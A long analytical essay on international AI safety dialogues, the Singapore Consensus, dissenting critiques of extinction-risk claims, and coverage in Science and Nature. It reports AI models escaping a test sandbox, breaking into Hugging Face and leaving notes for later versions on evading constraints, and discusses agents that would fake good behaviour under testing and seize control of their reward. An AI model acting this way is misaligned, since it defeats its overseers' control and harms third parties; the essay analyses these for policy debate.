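Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, started the dialogues in October 2023. Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The dialogues are a form of track II diplomacy, in which people from countries with strained relations talk unofficially. The best-known precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began discussing nuclear arms control in 1957.

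IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth.

| Meeting | Signatories | Organisers | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 18–20 October 2023 | 19 | The four founders, with CHAI, the safety research group FAR.AI and the Ditchley Foundation | Compulsory registration of powerful models |
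| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | 24 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Five red lines that no AI system may cross |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | 31 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Emergency plans, safety cases and ways to verify them |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | 32 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Verifiable red lines and safeguards against deception by AI |
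| London, 17–19 April 2026 | The four founders and others | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks |

The Safe AI Forum began as a project of FAR.AI and had become an independent non-profit by May 2025, according to FAR.AI's *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The Packard Foundation, an American charity, gave the forum $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, as the foundation's grant record shows. It is less clear who paid for the 2023 and 2024 meetings.

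In *International AI safety dialogues*, a handbook for organisers of meetings like these, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommend finding funders with no strong party ties and no reputation for being hawkish or dovish towards the countries involved. They point out that Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism.

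### What the signatories asked for

The Ditchley group published its statement the day before the Bletchley Park summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text. The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level, including copies of open-source models, and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A preprint of the *Science* paper, released four days after the Ditchley meeting ended, gave the same one-third figure. Six people put their names to both texts, so the Ditchley statement is not independent support for the figure.

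In Beijing the group wrote down specific prohibitions. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
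- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

To enforce these rules, the signatories proposed that countries admit AI products to their markets only from places whose regulations had passed an international audit. The signatories included scientists working in China and scientists working in the United States, and their proposal went further than anything the two governments had agreed to.

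However, "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" could mean different things in Washington and Beijing, as "family planning" did to the delegates in Cairo whom Miller describes. The statement also doesn't define human approval, so the rule on self-improvement is hard to apply to a company that uses AI to write code for its next model. The group acknowledged part of this problem by calling for tests that would make the red lines usable before any system came close to crossing one.

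In Venice, IDAIS turned to enforcement. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes an international body that would bring together national safety authorities and agree on emergency plans. Developers of the most capable models would need a "high-confidence safety case", which the signatories define as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. This standard is stricter than the safety case in the *Science* paper, and current methods probably can't meet it. The group also dropped the one-third funding figure and asked for research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research.

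The Venice statement also claims that "experts agree" AI matching or surpassing human intelligence is likely in the coming decades, and that many expect it imminently. The AI Impacts surveys only partly support this, because researchers' forecasts shifted by decades depending on how the question was worded. Futurism, a technology news site, found the text rather vague about what the risks were.

The Shanghai signatories made the strongest claim about existing AI, writing that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Bengio signed the statement in July 2025. That October, his team for the International AI Safety Report described the evidence of such behaviour as a small number of studies, mainly in laboratories. The two descriptions are compatible, since laboratory experiments can demonstrate a propensity. But an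 official who read only the Shanghai statement would probably think this behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

In London the group focused mostly on human attackers and mentioned loss of control mainly as a later danger. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) published the statement in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They wanted legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing and delay the release of dangerous models, and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders. The forecast is unusually specific for a document of this kind and can be checked in April 2027.

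### How the participants agree on a text

Public accounts of the dialogues include the timetable but little about the drafting. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), participants in Beijing spent the first day discussing technical and regulatory questions, produced a statement, and presented it to Chinese officials and company heads the next day. In Venice, the scientists also based a statement on the first day's sessions and showed it to policymakers on the second. Two dozen people could hardly write a text of that length from scratch in a day, so somebody probably brought a draft.

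The handbook is the best guide to the methods. Its co-author Fynn Heide was the press contact for the Ditchley meeting and went on to run the Safe AI Forum. Guest and colleagues stress that they had limited experience of such dialogues, and they offer advice rather than a record of any particular dialogue.

They suggest that facilitators begin by asking participants to identify shared goals and set aside broader disagreements, such as the rivalry between the United States and China. Facilitators should point out when people are talking past each other. If the group is deadlocked, facilitators can give the question to a smaller working group and choose its members partly for how easily they work together. Participants may use what they hear at the meeting but may not reveal who said it (the Chatham House rule).

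These are sensible ways to get people from rival countries to talk frankly. Some of them also produce agreement by excluding the most divisive subjects, and confidentiality keeps outsiders from learning which sentences were contested. As an alternative, the handbook mentions Paul Berg, the main organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, who invited journalists and believed this had kept the public from seeing it as a secretive meeting of scientists. Guest and colleagues think confidentiality is usually more valuable than openness to the press, but concede that it can seriously reduce accountability.

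### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore conference took place on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. According to the organisers, a planning committee of eight academics drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. The committee sent the draft to every participant, then revised it several times in response to written and spoken comments.

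This process is more open than an IDAIS meeting, because readers know where the draft came from and that everyone at the conference had a chance to comment on it. But in their account of it, the organisers do not explain how they chose the invitees or how many objections would have kept an item out. They write only that the result reflects "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". Seven of the eight committee members had signed an IDAIS statement, the *Science* paper or both.

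The priorities fall into three areas:

- Risk assessment is about finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes better tests for dangerous abilities, measurements that other laboratories can repeat, and secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without exposing it to theft.
- Development is about building trustworthy systems. Researchers need to specify what a system should do, design it to do that, and verify that it does.
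- Control is about what happens after release. It covers monitoring a system and intervening when it goes wrong, tracking AI across society, and making institutions better able to cope with the changes it brings.

The areas overlap. For example, engineers can treat a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons as part of the system they are building or as an outside control on it. Song and colleagues exclude research on AI policy.

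### Why research questions are easier to agree on

People can support the same research while disagreeing greatly about the size of the risk. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss L, someone thinks its probability is p, and a measure costing C would reduce that probability by a fraction r. The measure is worth its cost to that person if p × r × L is greater than C.

If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, a research programme that costs $100 million and removes 1% of the risk is worthwhile to anyone who puts the probability of disaster above 0.1%. A halt to AI development that costs $1 trillion and removes half the risk is worthwhile only to people who put that probability above 20%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a scientist who puts the probability at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can both sign a research agenda yet argue bitterly about a halt. Similarly, the AI Impacts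 respondents supported safety research far more than they supported a slowdown.

Rival companies and countries also have less to lose by cooperating on safety. Song and colleagues compare AI safety to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing to sell aircraft, because every crash hurts both of them. They think AI developers could similarly share risk thresholds, evaluation methods and ways to verify each other's claims. Guest and colleagues add that technical problems more often have a clear right answer that people can look for together.

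A list of research topics is also easy to agree on. The 2025 edition has 13 sub-sections, and a participant who cares about one of them loses nothing by accepting the other 12. Asking the participants to divide a fixed budget among the topics would have shown much more about their priorities. The list is still not neutral about extreme risk, because it includes research on how to assess loss of control, which a scientist who considers that danger a fantasy would not call a priority.

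Singapore held a second conference on 18–19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated the list and added resilience to accidents and misuse as a fourth area, because preventing harm had not been enough. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

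The 2026 edition describes itself as "not a policy document", but it goes beyond research questions. It calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt the best safety practices, and it includes a forecast that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years". A contributor might think biological misuse deserves study but doubt that forecast, and would still be named at the front of a text that presents it as part of a consensus. By adding forecasts, the organisers gave up part of the advantage of sticking to research questions.

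### What officials said and did

In China, the organisers of the Beijing dialogue reported that officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines. They didn't name or quote the officials, and they had an obvious interest in reporting a warm reception. After the Shanghai meeting, they described what the scientists told senior officials but not how the officials replied.

The involvement of Chinese institutions is better evidence of official interest. The Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the 2024 meeting, receives money from the central and city governments, according to Guest and colleagues. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Two people from a research institute under China's industry ministry signed the Shanghai statement, and the institute sent two people to Singapore in 2026. The government evidently allowed well-connected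 people to endorse red lines and international audits, but this did not commit it to adopting them.

Singapore's officials were the most involved. Two senior figures from its public bodies, including the head of its AI safety institute, signed the Venice statement. Staff of its media and technology regulator helped to write both editions of the Singapore Consensus, and its safety institute published the new edition as *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Singapore also organised a regional challenge to test AI models in Asian languages, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore as a neutral place to meet because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

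Western governments took part mostly through their technical staff. Employees of Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office contributed to both editions of the Singapore Consensus. Neither contributor list shows anyone employed by a United States federal agency, but both include people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No major Chinese technology company appears on the 2025 list, but Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei appear on the 2026 list. In Venice, the scientists presented their statement to a group of policymakers, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed it.

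The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, also cited the Ditchley and Beijing statements in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A citation or officials' attendance at a meeting is only weak evidence of influence on policy.

### Do hand-picked participants guarantee agreement?

The obvious objection to all of these texts is that the organisers invited people who would agree. The handbook by Guest and colleagues gives this objection some support. It recommends choosing participants who will "engage constructively", want to solve the problem under discussion and tend to follow the rules of the meeting. A scientist who thinks extreme risk is a distraction would struggle to meet those criteria.

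LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor, three prominent sceptics, signed none of the first four IDAIS statements and do not appear as contributors to either Singapore text. Six people signed all four of those IDAIS statements, including Heide and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI. In Shanghai, eight of the 32 signatories had posts at the three host organisations.

Selection can therefore explain why everyone at these meetings thinks extreme risks deserve urgent attention, but it explains much less about their agreement on details. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting in Athens about red lines for AI, the same subject as in Beijing. It states that the proposals "do not represent full consensus among participants", only ideas with notable support. People who care enough about red lines to attend a meeting on them can evidently still disagree about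 where to draw them, which makes the Beijing agreement on five specific lines more significant.

Attending does not always lead to signing, either. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is not on the organisers' list of signatories, although they named him among the prominent participants in Shanghai and his laboratory co-hosted the meeting. This could be for many reasons besides disagreement. The statements would be more convincing if the organisers routinely published how many people attended and how many declined to sign.

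The handbook also contains the closest thing to an answer from the organisers. Guest and colleagues want participants to build trust, and they see a public statement as a way to show that "some experts" in both countries are concerned, so that neither side neglects safety because it assumes the other will. Inviting people who are already worried makes sense for that purpose, and Guest and colleagues do not present such meetings as a way to sample scientific opinion. They also recommend inviting participants with diverse views about the other countries, a kind of diversity that matters for diplomacy.

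This is a good defence of the meetings, but it supports only the modest claim that some experts in China and the West are worried. That claim is true, and governments may find it useful to know. The Venice signatories wrote that "experts agree", but a meeting of invited guests can't establish what a whole field thinks. In Miller's terms, the dialogues have social diversity because the participants differ in nationality, which makes it harder to dismiss the concern as a Western tactic for holding China back, or a Chinese tactic for holding the West back. However, the participants differ little in their prior opinions about the risk. Guest and colleagues add that Chinese participants may be less free to say what they think, so the agreement across borders is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks.

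## Dissenting papers, and how Science and Nature treated both sides

The organisers of the international dialogues mostly invited people who already worried about extreme risk. Dissenting scientists made their case elsewhere, in open statements, essays and a review of published research. Some argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Others object that nobody can put a meaningful probability on extinction, or that AI safety is a much wider field than the warnings suggest. People can hold any of these views without believing that extinction is impossible, so the views are harder to refute than LeCun's claim that an AI takeover is preposterous.

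### Whether extreme risk distracts from present harm

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague. The four researchers rejected the letter. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

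Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), published the group's joint reply three days after the letter. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, which they had made themselves in 2021, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they thought the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" was hype that steered attention towards imaginary risks. They complained that it ignored exploitation of workers, theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

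The best argument from Bender, Gebru and their colleagues is that people who think of an AI system as something with a mind may blame it for the damage it does and forget the company that built it. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products do. They did not want academics to settle these questions, because many academics depend on money from Silicon Valley. They wanted a say for migrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatized by filtering AI outputs. Their objection to leaving these questions to academics also applies to the consensus papers, since computer scientists wrote most of them.

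Other academics made similar arguments that spring. After Hinton began speaking about the dangers of AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against "sci-fi dressed up as science" and pointed out that experts had been describing the present risks for years. *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, an article in The Conversation by senior European AI researchers, called AI that surpasses people at every task "even more speculative" than AI that matches them.

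In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan asked whether the people who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they wrote, the company leaders among the signatories should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. This is a fair challenge to the executives, but it is less of a problem for a scientist who thinks the danger is ten or twenty years away and that preparing for it will take that long.

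*Nature* published an editorial at the end of June 2023 headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that doomsday talk helps technology companies because it attracts investment and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

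Price and Connelly (2023) wrote a reply, *Nature and the Machines*, within a month. Huw Price, a philosopher, helped to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly was its director, so neither was neutral. They thought it absurd to assume people cannot worry about two things at once. They also saw connections between the two kinds of risk. For example, if addictive algorithms damage people's mental health, societies will find it harder to deal with every other threat.

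Jan Brauner, who co-wrote the *Science* paper on extreme risks, and Alan Chan, a doctoral student at Mila, took the same position in a TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023). According to its standfirst, work on current problems "could help prevent extinction threats". This is plausible for some problems. Better methods for checking what a model has learned would help with both biased decisions and hidden goals, but they would not help an artist whose work a company has copied.

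Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether the warnings distract people from present harms, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, which the journal PNAS published in 2025. People who read headlines about catastrophic AI risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but weaker evidence about officials and researchers, whose time is limited. The second International AI Safety Report left out bias, privacy and copyright, roughly as the critics had predicted.

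### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments using forecasts of AI risk, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that if its reason is a probability, somebody has to be able to explain where the number came from. They look at three ways to do this and argue that all of them fail for extinction from AI.

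One way to estimate a risk is to count how often the event happened in similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

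Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, even though nobody has recorded an impact big enough to threaten humanity. They have observed thousands of small impacts, they know how much rarer impacts become as size increases, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin world agriculture. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it.

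That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were as follows:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

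The estimates of an AI expert near the top of this range and a superforecaster near the bottom differ by a factor of at least 100. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament. Their written reasons contained almost no quantitative models, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare the reasons to ordinary people's speculation about superintelligent AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor show mathematically why a good record on other questions doesn't make a forecaster trustworthy about very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. She will greatly exaggerate one-in-a-million dangers. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred falls below her floor, and even then her error barely affects her score. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, the number of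 forecasts needed to detect her error grows roughly as 1/ε^4, where ε is her floor. For a floor of 0.01, that is about a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common rule, the number grows as 1/ε^6, which gives about a trillion.

These figures assume the two people forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score, but nobody has a record that long either.

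Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also makes it safer to guess high, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. They recommend that policymakers ignore researcher surveys that report only aggregate numbers, which would include the AI Impacts surveys.

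This is a strong argument against basing policy on any particular number, but a weaker one against the consensus documents, because most of them, including the *Science* paper, don't use such a number. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies better to Hinton when he talks about a 10% chance of extinction.

Their conclusion also goes further than their argument. They write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies in both directions, so they can't be confident of that either. They promised to defend the claim in a later essay, but as it stands it has the same weakness as the forecasts they reject.

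The main disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict others' freedom, while Price and Connelly place it on people who want to ignore the danger. Price and Connelly argue that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, they suggest the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is 38,000 times higher. By that standard, even the optimists' estimate is alarming, though Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that 0.38% is no more reliable than 12%.

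### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own view of the future in "AI as Normal Technology", a long essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but gradually and under human control. In "A guide to understanding AI as normal technology", they later conceded that the word had misled some readers and that ideally the title would have been "AI as Technology".

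Their main argument is that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, is slow. After researchers give AI a new ability, companies still have to turn it into products, employers have to reorganise work around those products, and regulators have to accept them. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt AI even more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan therefore expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

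If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that AI will spread slowly, people will have time to notice and correct problems, and they will decide how much power to hand over at each step. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that slow diffusion does not protect anyone from criminals, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

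To deal with misuse, they recommend resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They reject nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it. Nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable for nuclear weapons because building them requires enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to license models, restrict open releases and perhaps control what researchers publish, then do it all again for the next powerful technology.

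They prefer defences that work whatever the source of the attack. In cybersecurity, that means paying people who report software flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grid operators test their own systems. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They point out that automated tools that anyone could download have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders ended up benefiting from them.

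Many scientists on the other side support some of the same measures. The London dialogue of 2026 called for compulsory DNA screening, and the second Singapore Consensus added resilience as a research area. The two sides disagree about whether resilience is enough. It works well when a society survives the first attack and learns from it, as happened with computer worms, but a sufficiently lethal engineered virus might not allow that. The older hacking tools are also an imperfect comparison, because they find flaws but don't plan and carry out a whole attack.

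Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the political weakness of their proposal. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they describe the American government as bad at all three. They think this is why emergency powers look so tempting.

### Common ground with the authors of AI 2027

The best-known opposing forecast is AI 2027, a scenario also published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others described how companies might automate AI research and then quickly reach superintelligence. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, also replied directly to the normal technology essay. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control can work without alignment, and that policymakers can set "speculative" risks aside as a category. Another reply,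 *AI is not normal technology*, on the online forum LessWrong, grants that tests of AI often fail to measure its usefulness in real work, but argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement. The idea came from a workshop that July, where some of the co-authors looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any.

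Much of the agreement depends on strong AGI, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people at virtually every task. Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed it within the next decade. They disagree about how likely that is. When they wrote, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would slow its development. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

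The two sides agree on several points about extreme risk. Both say that nobody has solved alignment, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways tests often miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They oppose letting current AI control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also say that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous and "potentially catastrophic".

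The statement, published on the blog of the magazine Asterisk, shows that two of the most prominent sceptics accept that AI could cause a catastrophe under some conditions. Its policy list overlaps a good deal with that of the *Science* paper, but it omits licences for frontier AI and powers to halt its development, the measures that make sense only to people who think strong AGI may come soon. Six people wrote the statement or helped to draft it, so it is no better than the consensus papers as a guide to what the field thinks. Its one advantage as evidence is that its authors started out on opposite sides.

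### How broad AI safety research is

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) approached the dispute by counting papers. The review appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a specialist journal from *Nature*'s publisher. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worried that people had come to see AI safety as a project to prevent extinction, and that this could exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and make people who doubt the forecasts resist safety measures in general.

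They searched two large academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which they finished on 1 November 2023, produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by starting from 11 influential papers and following citations. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to a very narrow use. This left 383, about 14% of the total.

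Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails when a picture is blurred or someone has mislabelled its training data. The next largest concerned systems that people can't monitor or understand. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour, including AI that rewrites its own code or resists correction, and contained the few papers that discuss extinction directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long engineering tradition, like safety in aviation or medicine.

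Their search method made this result more likely. In machine learning, "robust" usually means able to cope with noise or attacks, so a search for that word will find a lot of research on noise. The databases also leave out most preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much of the work on extreme risk appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these omissions and advise caution. Their cut-off date was eight days after Bengio and his colleagues released the first version of the *Science* paper, so the review doesn't cover later changes in the field.

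Bengio and Russell worry about AI whose goals conflict with human preferences, but research on this problem went into a middle-sized group on "lack of control enforcement". The share of papers relevant to loss of control is therefore larger than the smallest category's share.

Even a perfect count would measure how much researchers work on a danger, not how serious it is. The same figures could support the *Science* paper by showing that researchers neglect extreme risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh might not object, since they say they don't want to diminish the importance of existential risk, and Kasirzadeh has written about such risks herself. They make a good case that AI safety is broader than the warnings imply, but this is consistent with everything the *Science* paper says about the danger.

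### How each side read the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models used unauthorised communication channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and gained internet access. OpenAI described these actions as misaligned with the goals of the models' tasks. Reuters also reported that one of the company's agents had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get around internal constraints, but could not establish whether the notes were connected to the attack.

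Bengio saw the attack as the kind of failure he had warned about, now happening outside the laboratory. Many people on social media were unimpressed. Casey Newton, a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, collected their reactions in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Some called the story a marketing stunt. Others thought it meant little because models have no intentions, or because the models were only imitating hacker stories in their training data. Newton replied that a company whose servers are under attack won't much care where the attacker got the idea. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics* also rejected the charge of hype, arguing that no laboratory would want such an incident.

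Attributing the social media reactions to Narayanan, Kapoor or the *Stochastic Parrots* group would be unfair. Kapoor and Narayanan had already agreed in the joint statement that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and the attack is consistent with that.

Some details support their preference for resilience. Platformer reports that Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself, because the Trump administration had made companies limit the models' cybersecurity abilities in order to stop attackers. It had to use Chinese open models instead.

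Other details are harder to reconcile with their arguments. The attack came from a model that OpenAI was still using only internally, so slow diffusion offered no protection. OpenAI also did not notice the attack for several days, which is evidence against the view that ordinary monitoring and control will be enough.

The attack fits the *Stochastic Parrots* group's argument about responsibility rather well, since OpenAI had built the models, reduced their safeguards and left them running. It fits less well with calling autonomous AI an imaginary risk, because a system acting against its developer's intentions did real harm to Hugging Face. The line between present harms and future dangers was therefore less clear than it had seemed in 2023.

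### What the two journals published

Leaving aside news stories, *Science* and *Nature* published at least the following on extreme AI risk, or on how to think about it, between June 2023 and January 2026:

- **Editorials.** *Nature* criticised doomsday talk in June 2023. In July *Science* ran "AI safety on whose terms?", in which the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that technical fixes alone cannot make AI safe. In December 2025 *Nature* published "Let 2026 be the year the world comes together for AI safety".
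- **Policy Forum and Comment articles.** *Science* published "Regulating advanced artificial agents" in April 2024, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in May, an article on AI and biosecurity in August, and a call for evidence-based AI policy in July 2025. *Nature* published a Comment article in November 2024 on how AI could increase the risk of pandemics.
- **Research papers.** In October 2025 *Science* published a study by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, who used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that software for screening DNA orders missed many of them until its developers updated it. In January 2026 *Nature* published an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained a language model to write insecure computer code. It then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people.
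- **Letters.** These seem to have played little part. Price and Connelly's reply to *Nature* circulated through an online archive of philosophy papers.

Most of the articles that warn of extreme risk are therefore commentary. The two research papers test individual steps towards a disaster, but their authors do not estimate how likely it is. Nobody knows how to run an experiment on human extinction, so this does not mean the journals neglected better evidence.

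The dissenters had less space in *Science*'s policy pages, but *Science* ran an editorial by Lazar and Nelson, and *Nature*'s editors took the dissenters' side. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh published in a journal from *Nature*'s publisher. Narayanan and Kapoor published their two main texts in their own newsletter and through the Knight Institute, so many scientists who read only the leading journals would have missed the most detailed case against the forecasts.

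### "Regulating advanced artificial agents"

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell made the most restrictive proposal in either journal. Their *Science* article, published about six weeks before the one on extreme risks, concerns what they call long-term planning agents, which are AI systems that choose plans by estimating how well each would serve a goal over a long period.

Their argument starts with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as much reward as possible. People normally control the reward and can withhold it if the system behaves badly. A sufficiently capable agent that plans far ahead would have a reason to secure the reward permanently, even if it had no hostility toward people. This could mean taking control of the reward and preventing people from interfering.

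Developers would normally test for such behaviour before release. Cohen and his colleagues argue that testing this kind of agent would be dangerous if the test gave it a real chance to escape human control, because the agent might succeed. Without that chance, the test would be uninformative, because a capable agent could recognise this and behave well until it had a better opportunity. They conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should control the resources needed to make them.

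The April article is much stricter than "Managing extreme AI risks", which would let developers go ahead if they could show that the risks were acceptable. Bengio, Hadfield and Russell signed both. The positions are compatible, because a developer who can't test a system safely can't make a convincing safety case for it. But only the April article openly calls for a ban.

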